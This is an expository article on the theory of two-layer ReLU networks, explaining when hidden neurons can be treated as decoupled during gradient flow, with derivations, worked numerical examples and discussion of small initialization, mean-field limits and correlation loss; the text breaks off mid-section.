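# When Hidden Neurons Can Be Treated as Independent During Gradient Descent

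## The network, gradient flow and two meanings of independence

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The network's output is a weighted sum of the values from its many neurons. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the prediction error. Such networks, also called two-layer networks, are among the simplest models that learn features, because during training their hidden weights can turn toward the directions in input space on which the labels depend.

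The mathematics is still hard because the prediction error depends on every neuron, so each neuron's path depends on the paths of the others. Many proofs avoid this difficulty by showing that, for some period of training, the neurons barely affect one another. They then need only solve the motion of one neuron and start enough neurons at random that every feature ends up with at least one. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to prove that neurons specialize when the data fall into clusters. The approach draws on an older observation that, early in training, neurons converge to one of finitely many directions determined by the dataset. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) credits this observation to a 2018 paper.

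### The network and its training

The network has $m$ hidden neurons and computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ is an input with $d$ coordinates, $w_j$ is the vector of neuron $j$'s input weights, and the number $a_j$ is its output weight. The activation function $\varphi$ is usually the ReLU, $\varphi(t)=\max(t,0)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore active on the half of input space where $w_j\cdot x>0$ and outputs zero on the other half. Doubling $w_j$ doubles the neuron's output, so one can study the direction and size of $w_j$ separately.

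Training lowers the squared loss $L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-y)^2]$, where $y$ is the label and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which every weight $\theta$ follows the differential equation $d\theta/dt=-\partial L/\partial\theta$ in continuous time $t$. Theorists like it because it removes the error that finite steps add. Averaging over the whole input distribution (population gradient flow) also removes sampling noise. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) solves the equation numerically, using an ODE solver on 10,000 Gaussian inputs with 50 random starts for each target function.

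Most of this work uses the teacher-student setting, in which a known function, the teacher, generates the labels and a network, the student, learns to match it. Because the teacher's feature directions are known, one can check whether a neuron has aligned with one. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network as the teacher, $\varphi(v_1\cdot x)+\varphi(v_2\cdot x)$, and a student of the same form. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear teacher, which two ReLU neurons pointing in opposite directions can reproduce exactly. Both papers assume standard Gaussian inputs.

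### The equation for one neuron

The output $f$ changes at rate $\varphi(w_j\cdot x)$ with $a_j$, and at rate $a_j\mathbf 1\{w_j\cdot x>0\}\,x$ with $w_j$, where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 on inputs that activate the neuron and 0 elsewhere. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{da_j}{dt}=\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x)\big],\qquad \frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\mathbf 1\{w_j\cdot x>0\}\,x\big].$$

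The difference $y-f(x)$ is the residual, the part of the label that the network has not yet fitted. Multiplying out the second equation splits it in two:

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=\underbrace{a_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\mathbf 1\{w_j\cdot x>0\}\,x\big]}_{\text{target term}}\;-\;\underbrace{a_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\mathbf 1\{w_j\cdot x>0\}\,x\big]}_{\text{interaction term}}.$$

The equation for $a_j$ splits the same way, into a target term that depends only on neuron $j$ and the labels and an interaction term that depends on every neuron in the network through $f$.

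It also contains neuron $j$ itself, because $f$ includes that neuron's own output. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) separates these parts into a "self-energy" that penalizes large weights and a kernel that measures how much the activations of two different neurons overlap. Isolated-neuron dynamics, the motion that remains when the interaction term is zero, drop both. Without the self-energy, nothing stops a neuron from growing after it has fitted its share of the labels, so the simplified equations can describe how a neuron's weight vector turns but not how training ends.

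The squared loss likewise splits into parts. Li and colleagues expand it into a constant, a sum of correlations $-\sum_j a_j\,\mathbb{E}[y\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x)]$ called the correlation loss, and a remainder that is quadratic in the network's output. Each summand in the correlation loss involves a single neuron, so gradient flow on this loss is exactly the isolated-neuron dynamics. Some researchers train on the correlation loss from the start, which makes the neurons independent by construction but changes the algorithm.

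### Two neurons, with numbers

A small example with two-dimensional Gaussian inputs and the linear teacher $y=\theta_\star\cdot x$, where $\theta_\star=(1,0)$, shows where the interaction comes from. For this kind of teacher, Tsikouras and colleagues prove that $\mathbb{E}[y\,\mathbf 1\{w\cdot x>0\}\,x]=\tfrac12\theta_\star$ for every nonzero $w$. This follows from symmetry. Flipping the sign of $x$ leaves $(\theta_\star\cdot x)\,x$ unchanged and swaps the half of input space where the neuron is active with the half where it is silent, so each half contributes half of the full expectation.

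Let neuron 1 point along the teacher direction and neuron 2 at right angles to it, with every weight of size $s$: $w_1=(s,0)$, $w_2=(0,s)$, $a_1=a_2=s$. The velocity of $w_1$ then has these parts:

| Contribution to $dw_1/dt$ | $s=0.1$ | $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target term | (0.05, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Interaction term: neuron 1's own output | (−0.0005, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Interaction term: neuron 2's output | (−0.00016, −0.00025) | (−0.16, −0.25) |
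| Sum | (0.04934, −0.00025) | (−0.16, −0.25) |

With small weights, the interaction term is about 1.4% of the target term, and neuron 1 grows along the teacher direction almost as if it were alone. With weights of size 1, the interaction term is larger than the target term, and neuron 1 shrinks and turns away from the teacher direction, even though it starts exactly aligned with it. The target term is proportional to $s$ and the interaction term to $s^3$, so the ratio of interaction to target falls as $s^2$ when the weights shrink.

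Neuron 2 affects neuron 1 only through the residual. At the input $x=(1,1)$, where the label is 1, the small network outputs 0.02, so the residual is 0.98. The large network outputs 2, so the residual is −1. Replacing neuron 2 with two neurons that have the same input weights and half its output weight each leaves the output $f$ unchanged at every input, so the velocity of neuron 1 is also unchanged. Göring and colleagues point out that all neurons share one residual and differ only in how they weight it across inputs.

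If the interaction term vanishes, the coupled system of $m$ neurons becomes $m$ copies of one small system with different random starts. For example, Abedsoltan and colleagues train networks with 4,096 neurons on 60-dimensional inputs. Leaving biases aside, such a network has 249,856 coupled unknowns, while a single neuron has 61. Because an isolated neuron's final state depends only on its initial state, independent starts also give independent outcomes. Whether the network finds every feature then becomes a question about repeated random draws.

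### Two meanings of "decoupled"

The word "decoupled" has two meanings in this literature, and a theorem about one does not carry over to the other.

In one usage, neurons do not affect each other because the network's output is negligible. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* that, with a small initialization scale, the output stays far below the target during early feature learning, so each neuron responds mainly to its own correlation with the target and the neurons are "approximately decoupled". They add that this fails at standard initialization, where the output matters from the start. Independence can also hold between groups of neurons. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) defines "decoupled autonomous systems", in which two sets of neurons evolve without interacting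 with each other. These systems match the real network as long as the neurons stay in the regions of weight space they occupied after early alignment.

The second meaning of independence applies to very wide networks. When the output is divided by $m$, $f$ is an average over neurons. As $m$ grows, each neuron's contribution goes to zero, and the average converges to a value that depends only on the distribution of neurons. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, write a neuron's velocity in this mean-field limit as a target part plus an interaction part, and the interaction part can be as large as the target part. Neurons that start as independent draws stay independent, because they affect each other only through the average, which is deterministic in the limit. Propagation of chaos refers to how closely this holds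 at finite width. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a static version, in which any fixed finite set of neurons is an independent sample from one shared distribution that solves a self-consistency equation.

An experiment by Dmitry and Lauren in *Mean field sequence* shows the difference. They trained a wide network in the usual way, froze it as a background, and then trained 2,048 single neurons against it one at a time, so the new neurons never interacted with each other. Together, the new neurons formed the same pattern of weights as the original network and reached a very similar loss. When the background was wrong, they did not line up with it. The new neurons were statistically independent, but they were not isolated, because their motion depended heavily on the rest of the network.

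The two kinds of independence also require different conditions. Isolation needs small weights, and in the plain sum used above, adding neurons at a fixed initialization scale $\varepsilon$ weakens the guarantee because the bound on the output grows like $m\varepsilon^2$. The mean-field limit needs many neurons and does not require the output to be small. Isolation also ends once the network starts to fit the labels, whereas the mean-field description can in principle follow training to the end.

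In informal use, "mean-field decoupling" covers both situations. *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (2021) uses the term as a section title, and there it means that neurons fluctuate independently once self-consistent averages replace the coupling. Dmitry and Lauren call mean-field theory "a vague term with many meanings". Göring and colleagues warn that mean-field scaling, the factor $1/m$ in front of the sum, is not the same as mean-field theory. They also describe an infinite-width limit with a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in which all interactions disappear and the neurons keep their initial distribution, so the network learns no features. The meaning of "decoupled" therefore depends on whether the author assumes that the output is close to zero or close to its average.

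### Hermite polynomials and the strength of the first signal

An isolated neuron moves at a speed that depends on how well its random starting direction correlates with the target. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials measure this. The first four, in normalized form, are

$$h_0=1,\quad h_1(z)=z,\quad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3(z)=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6}.$$

For a standard Gaussian $z$, the average of $h_j(z)h_k(z)$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. Any function $g$ with finite $\mathbb{E}[g(z)^2]$ can be written as $\sum_k c_k h_k$ with coefficients $c_k=\mathbb{E}[g(z)h_k(z)]$. For example, $z^2=1+\sqrt2\,h_2(z)$.

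Zhou and colleagues rely on a formula that makes the expansion useful. For unit vectors $w$ and $v$, the average of $h_k(w\cdot x)\,h_\ell(v\cdot x)$ is $(w\cdot v)^k$ when $k=\ell$ and zero otherwise. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction $w$ typically has an overlap $w\cdot v$ of about $1/\sqrt d$ with a given feature direction $v$. For $d=100$ this overlap is about 0.1, so the effect of the target's degree-1 part on the neuron is multiplied by 0.1, and the effect of its degree-3 part by 0.001.

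The information exponent is the lowest degree above zero at which the target's Hermite coefficient is nonzero. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced it in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. The ReLU has exponent 1, because $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(z)\,z]=\tfrac12$. The function $|z|$ has exponent 2 and $h_3$ has exponent 3. For single-pass training on the squared loss, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) gives the time to find a hidden direction as roughly $d$ to the power of the exponent minus one. With $d=100$, the search takes about 100 times as long for exponent 3 as for exponent 2. This scaling applies to methods that correlate with the labels. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in their *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models*, note that such methods are not optimal, because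 transforming the labels first can lower the exponent.

Using the exponent requires the student's activation to have a nonzero coefficient at the same degree. The ReLU's degree-3 coefficient is zero, so on centered Gaussian inputs a ReLU neuron without a bias has no correlation with an $h_3$ target. Abedsoltan and colleagues can pair the two because their clusters have nonzero means, which shift the inputs and restore the correlation. The exponent also describes only the easiest direction when a target has several. Li and colleagues show that their two-neuron teacher produces a degree-1 signal along the bisector of $v_1$ and $v_2$, while the direction that distinguishes $v_1$ from $v_2$ first appears at degree 2.

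When the signal is weak, a neuron takes longer to align, so the interaction term has to stay negligible for longer. Anyone who makes or checks a decoupled argument has to answer five questions. Is the interaction term small at the start? How long does it stay small, compared with the time a neuron needs to align? Where does an isolated neuron go? Are there enough random neurons for every feature to get one? What happens once the output is no longer negligible and the neurons begin to affect one another?

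## Dropping the interaction term, and how long that is valid

The interaction term is small when the starting weights are small, but a proof also has to show that its accumulated effect stays small until the neurons have aligned with features, because gradient flow can amplify small differences between two paths. Abedsoltan and colleagues show this in a short tracking lemma that compares each neuron in the full network with an isolated neuron that starts in the same direction.

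The model is a ReLU network without biases, trained by population gradient flow on the squared loss. The inputs come from $K$ equally likely Gaussian clusters in $d=2K$ dimensions. Each cluster has a mean of length 1 and its own predictive direction, and the label is $h_3$ of the input's coordinate along that direction. The hidden weights start at $w_j(0)=\varepsilon\,\omega_j^0$, with the directions $\omega_j^0$ drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. All output weights start at zero, so the network's initial output is zero.

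### Separating a neuron's size from its direction

The first step finds a quantity that training leaves unchanged. Multiply the equation for $a_j$ by $a_j$, and take the dot product of the equation for $w_j$ with $w_j$. Since $\mathbf 1\{w_j\cdot x>0\}\,(w_j\cdot x)=\varphi(w_j\cdot x)$, both calculations give $a_j\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x)]$. The squared lengths $a_j^2$ and $\|w_j\|^2$ therefore grow at the same rate, and their difference keeps its initial value:

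$$\|w_j\|^2-a_j^2=\varepsilon^2 .$$

The hyperbolic functions satisfy $\cosh^2u-\sinh^2u=1$, so a single number $u_j$ can describe both sizes, and a unit vector $\omega_j$ can describe the direction:

$$a_j=\varepsilon\sinh u_j,\qquad w_j=\varepsilon\cosh(u_j)\,\omega_j .$$

Each neuron starts at $u_j=0$. Near zero the output weight is about $\varepsilon u_j$, and for large $|u_j|$ both sizes are about $\varepsilon e^{|u_j|}/2$. Substituting these expressions into the gradient-flow equations gives

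$$\frac{du_j}{dt}=\Phi(\omega_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[f\,\varphi(\omega_j\cdot x)\big],$$

$$\frac{d\omega_j}{dt}=\tanh(u_j)\Big(\nabla\Phi(\omega_j)-(I-\omega_j\omega_j^{\top})\,\mathbb{E}\big[f\,\mathbf 1\{\omega_j\cdot x>0\}\,x\big]\Big),$$

where $\Phi(\omega)=\mathbb{E}[y\,\varphi(\omega\cdot x)]$ is the correlation between the labels and a neuron with direction $\omega$. The gradient $\nabla\Phi$ is taken along the sphere, and the matrix $I-\omega_j\omega_j^\top$ removes any component that would change the length of $\omega_j$.

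The factor $\varepsilon$ has cancelled everywhere except inside $f$. Deleting the two terms that contain $f$ therefore leaves isolated-neuron dynamics that do not involve $\varepsilon$, namely $du/dt=\Phi(\omega)$ and $d\omega/dt=\tanh(u)\nabla\Phi(\omega)$. We change variables because both paths shrink to zero with $\varepsilon$ in the original ones, so even a useless approximation would have a small error. In the new variables, the isolated path is the same curve for every $\varepsilon$, and only the disturbance shrinks with $\varepsilon$.

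The isolated equations also describe the start of a neuron's training. At $u=0$ the direction does not move. The output weight first takes the sign of $\Phi(\omega^0)$, and then the direction turns to increase $|\Phi|$. In this setting, it ends at a single cluster.

The change of variables relies on the identity $\varphi(ct)=c\,\varphi(t)$ for $c>0$, which holds for the ReLU but not for smooth activations such as GELU. The proof therefore does not cover smooth activations, though the phenomenon may still occur with them. Abedsoltan and colleagues found in experiments with 25 clusters that 78% of active GELU neurons had specialized, compared with 16% of active ReLU neurons.

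### Bounding the network's output

Gradient flow never increases the loss. At the start $f=0$ and $\mathbb{E}[y^2]=1$, so the root-mean-square residual starts at 1 and can never exceed it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how fast any neuron can grow:

$$\left|\frac{du_j}{dt}\right|=\big|\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\varphi(\omega_j\cdot x)]\big|\le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}=\sqrt{d+1}.$$

Let $A=\sqrt{d+1}$. Up to a chosen time $T$, every neuron satisfies $|u_j|\le AT$ for any width and any $\varepsilon$. This bound holds without assuming that the output is small, so the argument is not circular.

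Neuron $j$ contributes at most $A\,|a_j|\,\|w_j\|$ to the root-mean-square output, and $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|=\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\sinh(2|u_j|)$. Adding up all $m$ neurons gives

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}\;\le\; A\,m\,\varepsilon^2e^{2AT}\qquad\text{for } 0\le t\le T.$$

For fixed $T$, the output is therefore of order $m\varepsilon^2$. The two interaction terms in the new equations are at most $A$ times the output, so they are also of order $m\varepsilon^2$.

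### Grönwall's inequality

A small disturbance at every moment does not by itself guarantee a small deviation at the end. Let $D(t)$ be the largest gap, over all $m$ neurons, between $(u_j,\omega_j)$ in the full network and the corresponding isolated neuron. The gap starts at zero and has two sources of growth. The interaction adds at most $C m\varepsilon^2$ per unit of time, for some constant $C$. In addition, two isolated neurons that are already apart can separate further, at a rate of at most $\ell$ times their distance, where $\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the isolated equations. Together,

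$$D(t)\le \ell\int_0^t D(s)\,ds+C m\varepsilon^2\,t .$$

Grönwall's inequality states that any function satisfying such a bound also satisfies

$$D(t)\le C m\varepsilon^2\,t\,e^{\ell t}.$$

In the bound, the interaction adds error at a small, steady rate, and the accumulated error grows exponentially at rate $\ell$, like compound interest. With $\ell=1$ and error added at $10^{-4}$ per unit of time, the bound is 0.07 at $t=5$ but 22 at $t=10$. The second value does not constrain direction, since two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart.

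For small enough $\varepsilon$, the inequality implies that every neuron in the full network stays within $L_T\,m\,\varepsilon^2$ of its isolated counterpart up to time $T$. This is the tracking lemma, and its constant $L_T$ depends on $T$ and $K$ but not on $\varepsilon$.

The Lipschitz constant exists only because the expectation is over the whole Gaussian mixture. A ReLU neuron switches abruptly between active and inactive, but when two neurons have nearly equal directions, one is active and the other inactive only on a thin wedge of inputs, whose probability shrinks with the angle between the directions. On a finite dataset, the velocity jumps whenever a neuron's boundary crosses a data point, so a proof for finite data needs a different way to compare the two paths.

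### How the valid period depends on $\varepsilon$

If every $u_j$ grows at rate 1 and each feature $\varphi(\omega_j\cdot x)$ has root-mean-square size 1, the output bound is $m\varepsilon^2\sinh(2t)/2$. The table gives the time when this bound reaches 0.1, a tenth of the label size.

| Initialization scale $\varepsilon$ | 200 neurons | 20,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
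| 0.0001 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.000001 | 10.7 | 8.4 |

Once $\sinh(2t)$ is close to $e^{2t}/2$, the time at which the bound reaches a threshold $c$ is about

$$t\approx\log\frac1\varepsilon-\frac12\log\frac{m}{4c}.$$

Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10 extends the valid period by 2.3 units of time, however small $\varepsilon$ already is, so making the weights a thousand times smaller only extends it from 3.8 to 10.7. Multiplying the width by 100 has the same effect as multiplying $\varepsilon$ by 10. The Grönwall factor $e^{\ell t}$ can shorten the guaranteed period further, but the period still grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

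The constants in the lemma are too loose for choosing $\varepsilon$. For 25 clusters, the bound allows $u_j$ to grow at rate $\sqrt{51}\approx 7.1$. Abedsoltan and colleagues also derive a maximum of about $0.047/K$ for $\Phi$, so an isolated neuron grows at a rate of at most 0.002 when $K=25$, more than three thousand times slower. The lemma establishes that a suitable $\varepsilon$ exists, but estimating it numerically would require the sharper rate.

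Whether a given period is long enough depends on how quickly the neurons align. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* compares the two times for binary classification with $n$ training points. Alignment takes time of order $\log n/\sqrt\mu$, where $\mu$ is a lower bound on how strongly inputs with the same label correlate and inputs with different labels anticorrelate. The period of small weights ends at a time of order $\tfrac1n\log\frac{1}{\sqrt m\,\varepsilon}$. Alignment finishes first if $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

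$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n}{\sqrt\mu}\log n\Big).$$

Ignoring the unspecified constants, the exponential is about $10^{-400}$ for $n=100$ and $\mu=0.25$, which is too small for standard double-precision arithmetic to represent as a positive number. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and neurons can align from much larger starting weights. But because the period grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$, any proof that overestimates the alignment time must assume an exponentially smaller $\varepsilon$.

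### The order of limits

The quantities in the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues have to be chosen in a particular order:

1. Fix the number of clusters $K$ and the width $m$, and draw the starting directions.
2. Choose a tolerance $\delta$ for how far each neuron may be from its cluster's directions.
3. Find a time $T_\delta$ by which all $m$ isolated neurons are within $\delta/2$ of their final directions. This time does not depend on $\varepsilon$.
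4. Make $\varepsilon$ small enough that the tracking error $L_{T_\delta}m\varepsilon^2$ is also at most $\delta/2$.

The last step requires $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\delta/(2L_{T_\delta}m)}$, so the permitted scale depends on everything chosen before it. For a fixed network, the theorem guarantees specialization at all sufficiently small scales, but it does not cover a sequence of increasingly wide networks that all start at $\varepsilon=0.001$.

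Increasing the width at fixed $\varepsilon$ breaks the argument in two ways. The more direct one is that the output grows. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $t=3.8$, the simplified bound is 0.1 for 200 neurons and 10 for 20,000 neurons, which is ten times the size of the labels. One might hope that the neurons' contributions partly cancel, so that the true output would grow more slowly than $m$. In this setting they do not cancel. The network's correlation with the labels is

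$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\|w_j\|\,\Phi(\omega_j),$$

and each isolated neuron chooses the sign of $a_j$ to match that of $\Phi(\omega_j)$, so every term is positive. Since $\mathbb{E}[y^2]=1$, the root-mean-square output is at least as large as this sum. As long as the neurons follow their isolated paths, the output really does grow in proportion to $m$, and beyond some width the isolated description contradicts itself.

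The other problem is the alignment time. The theorem requires every neuron to have aligned by $T_\delta$, and a larger random sample contains neurons that start closer to the boundary between two clusters and take longer to align. The error bound grows exponentially with $T_\delta$. A proof that needs only one aligned neuron per feature could use a shorter time than $T_\delta$, because it would not have to wait for the slowest neurons.

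Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink faster than $1/\sqrt m$ removes the growth of the output. Dividing the network's output by $m$ and speeding up training by the same factor also removes it, since this leaves the target term unchanged and replaces $m\varepsilon^2$ with $\varepsilon^2$. Neither change shortens the wait for the slowest neuron. The number of clusters also cannot grow freely at fixed $\varepsilon$, because $A=\sqrt{2K+1}$ appears in the exponent.

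Time also has to stay fixed while $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. At time $T_\delta$ the neurons point in useful directions, but the network described by the theorem does not yet predict anything. Its output is still of order $m\varepsilon^2$, and the loss is still close to its initial value of ½. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed and time grows, the output eventually becomes comparable to the labels and the approximation fails. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, a survey that also covers the early training of ReLU networks, write that the dynamics then seem hard to predict in general, but that training often passes through phases in which the output is almost constant, and a similar analysis seems possible within each of them.

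### Classification with small weights

The argument also applies to losses other than the squared loss. Chou and colleagues describe the general method of replacing the network's output with zero wherever it appears in the derivative of the loss. The derivative then depends only on the label, so each neuron's updates don't depend on the other neurons' weights. For the squared loss, this derivative is $-y$. With labels $\pm1$, it is also $-y$ for the exponential loss $e^{-yf}$ and for the logistic loss in the form $2\log(1+e^{-yf})$, so isolated neurons follow the same equations under all three losses.

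With more than two classes, the network has one output per class, and the softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If all outputs are zero, each of the $K$ classes gets probability $1/K$. For three classes, the outputs $(0.02,\,0,\,-0.01)$ give probabilities of 0.339, 0.332 and 0.329, so the residual for an input of the first class is close to $(2/3,-1/3,-1/3)$ regardless of what any particular neuron computes. The prediction stays in the gradient as a known constant, and the neurons decouple just as they do in regression.

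Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) turn this into a proof in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*. Neural collapse is the tendency of a trained classifier to give inputs of the same class nearly the same internal features. They study orthogonally separable data, in which any two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one if they don't. Each neuron's input-weight and output-weight vectors start with equal lengths of order $\varepsilon$. With $K$ classes, the proof bounds the distance between the predicted probabilities and $1/K$ by $8/\sqrt K$ times the length of the output-weight vector, if that length is at most ¼.

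Their bound on the weights faces a circular problem: the growth rate of the weights depends on the output, and the output depends on the weights. They resolve it by considering the first moment at which the output exceeds a chosen limit. Before that moment the growth rate is under control, and Grönwall's inequality, in the form "if $dz/dt\le rz$ then $z(t)\le e^{rt}z(0)$", shows that no neuron can have grown enough to break the limit before

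$$T=\frac{1}{4n}\log\frac{1}{\sqrt m\,\varepsilon},$$

for $n$ inputs of length at most 1. Until then every squared weight length is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$ and the output is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt m$. Growing from $\varepsilon^2$ to $\varepsilon/\sqrt m$ at rate $2n$ would take twice as long as $T$, and the margin absorbs the output's own effect on the growth rate.

For 100 inputs, 50 neurons and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the guaranteed period is 0.012 and the output stays below 0.015. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.000001 lengthens the period to 0.030, and the period again depends logarithmically on $\varepsilon$. Both periods are short because the loss here is a sum over inputs rather than an average, which speeds up training by a factor of $n$.

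On orthogonally separable data, a second kind of independence appears once the neurons have aligned. A neuron that points toward one class is inactive on inputs from all the others, so the loss splits into one sum per class, each involving only the neurons aligned with that class. Neurons within a group still interact, but the groups do not affect one another. Unlike the initial independence, which lasts only while the weights are small, this separation comes from the geometry of the data and lasts for the rest of training, however large the outputs become.

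The theorem for more than two classes has demanding conditions, whereas random starting directions satisfy the two-class requirements with high probability. With $K$ classes, each neuron must already start near one class, and its output weights must have a cosine of at least $1-\frac{1}{2(K-1)}$ with that class's centered label. This threshold is 0.75 for three classes and 0.94 for ten, so the theorem does not cover ordinary random initialization. It also restricts the data, requiring cosines above roughly 0.82 between inputs of the same class when there are three classes and inputs have length 1.

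Min and colleagues expect the condition on the data to be unnecessary in practice. They trained a network with 50 hidden neurons on images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, starting from Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. After they subtracted the mean image, the data were approximately orthogonally separable, and the trained weights showed the structure the theorem predicts. This supports the qualitative picture at a realistic initialization scale, but on an easy problem with few classes.

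### Changing the algorithm instead

The other way to make neurons independent is to change the training procedure so that the interaction term is absent or harmless. Zhou and colleagues list correlation loss and layer-wise training, along with small initialization, as common ways to reduce how much the network's current output affects the gradient. Authors often combine them.

Correlation loss has no interaction term, so the neurons stay independent throughout training, at any width and without a bound on the network's output. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* uses this to reduce a network of any width to a single student neuron on the unit sphere, whose loss is a sum of terms, each a function of its angle to one teacher neuron. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024) considers targets that are sums of $k$ functions, each of a single direction, with no Hermite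 components of degree 1 or 2. When the directions are orthogonal, each neuron converges to the nearest one, so the proof can follow neurons to their limits instead of stopping at a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the paper's simulations, the method fails once the directions are too similar.

The price is that correlation loss has no minimum when the weights are free to grow. Doubling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights multiplies its correlation loss by four, so a negative loss can fall forever. Researchers therefore usually normalize the neurons, resetting each weight vector to length 1 after every step or projecting out the part of the gradient that would change its length. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024), the first stage of training combines normalization with correlation loss. For a target with components of degree 2 and degree $L$ along the first $P$ coordinate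 axes, a neuron with coordinates $v_k$ approximately follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}v_k^2\approx 2\,\mathbf 1\{k\le P\}\big(2+L v_k^{L-2}\big)v_k^2-2\Big(2\sum_{i\le P}v_i^2+L\sum_{i\le P}|v_i|^L\Big)v_k^2 .$$

Every quantity on the right-hand side belongs to the same neuron, so different neurons do not affect each other. The second term comes from the normalization and shrinks all of a neuron's coordinates at the same relative rate, which makes them compete with each other. The paper offers this equation as a heuristic. Its formal proof covers online stochastic gradient descent, which uses new samples at each step, so the proof also has to control sampling noise.

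Normalized neurons cannot adjust how much they contribute to the output, so training needs two stages. Layer-wise training first trains the hidden weights while the output weights stay fixed, then fits the output weights to the learned features. With the hidden weights fixed, the second stage is ordinary linear regression, which has no bad local minima. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a version in which the output weights are either fixed random signs or trained on a fresh batch of data. Fresh data simplify the analysis because the features do not depend on the samples used in the regression.

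Layer-wise training does not by itself make the neurons independent. If the first stage uses the squared loss, $f$ still appears in the gradient of every hidden neuron, and removing it still requires small outputs or the correlation loss. A "small initialization" does not guarantee small outputs either. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* uses the phrase for hidden weights with variance $1/d$ per coordinate, which gives each neuron a length of about 1. Zhou and colleagues call the same distribution standard initialization. The size of the output also depends on the output weights, the width and any factor in front of the sum.

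Results for an algorithm modified to omit the interaction term do not carry over automatically, because that term can change which features the network finds. Suppose the target is $h_3(x_1)+h_3(x_2)$, the student neurons also use $h_3$, and one neuron has already fitted the first part. A second neuron with direction $(0.8,\,0.6)$ has correlation $0.8^3=0.512$ with the first part of the target and $0.6^3=0.216$ with the second. Under correlation loss, this neuron turns toward the first direction, which the network has already learned, because its equation does not depend on the other neuron. Under squared loss, the residual no longer contains the first part, so the neuron turns toward the second direction.

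In this example, training on the correlation loss misses a feature that ordinary training would find, so a theorem about correlation loss may require more neurons than ordinary training needs. Interaction can also hurt training, for instance by weakening the signal a neuron is following before the neuron has aligned. Transferring a result in either direction therefore requires a separate comparison of the two algorithms. The tracking lemma is one such comparison, since isolated neurons follow gradient flow on the correlation loss, but it covers only small weights and a period of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

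## Solving the motion of a single neuron

Without the interaction term, the state of a neuron consists of its direction $\omega$ and its size variable $u$, which follow

$$\frac{du}{dt}=\Phi(\omega),\qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=\tanh(u)\,\nabla\Phi(\omega),\qquad \Phi(\omega)=\mathbb{E}[y\,\varphi(\omega\cdot x)].$$

Both equations depend on the function $\Phi$. Its local maxima and minima on the sphere are the features that an isolated neuron can align with, and its slope near a random starting point determines how long alignment takes.

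### Gradient ascent with a changing speed

The factor $\tanh(u)$ equals $a/\|w\|$, the output weight divided by the length of the input-weight vector, and lies between −1 and 1. It affects how fast the direction moves along the slope of $\Phi$, but not the path itself. The direction moves uphill if the output weight is positive and downhill if it is negative.

When the output weight starts at zero, the sign it first takes is permanent. Suppose $\Phi(\omega^0)=c>0$. Then $u$ immediately becomes positive, after which $d\Phi/dt=\tanh(u)\,\|\nabla\Phi\|^2$ cannot be negative. So $\Phi$ stays at or above $c$, $u$ grows at a rate of at least $c$, and the sign never changes. If $c<0$, the same argument holds with the signs reversed. Either way, $|\Phi|$ never decreases, and $|\tanh(u)|$ approaches 1 as $|u|$ grows. Starting from a zero output weight delays the motion by at most $(\log 2)/|c|$ compared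 with ordinary gradient ascent on $|\Phi|$.

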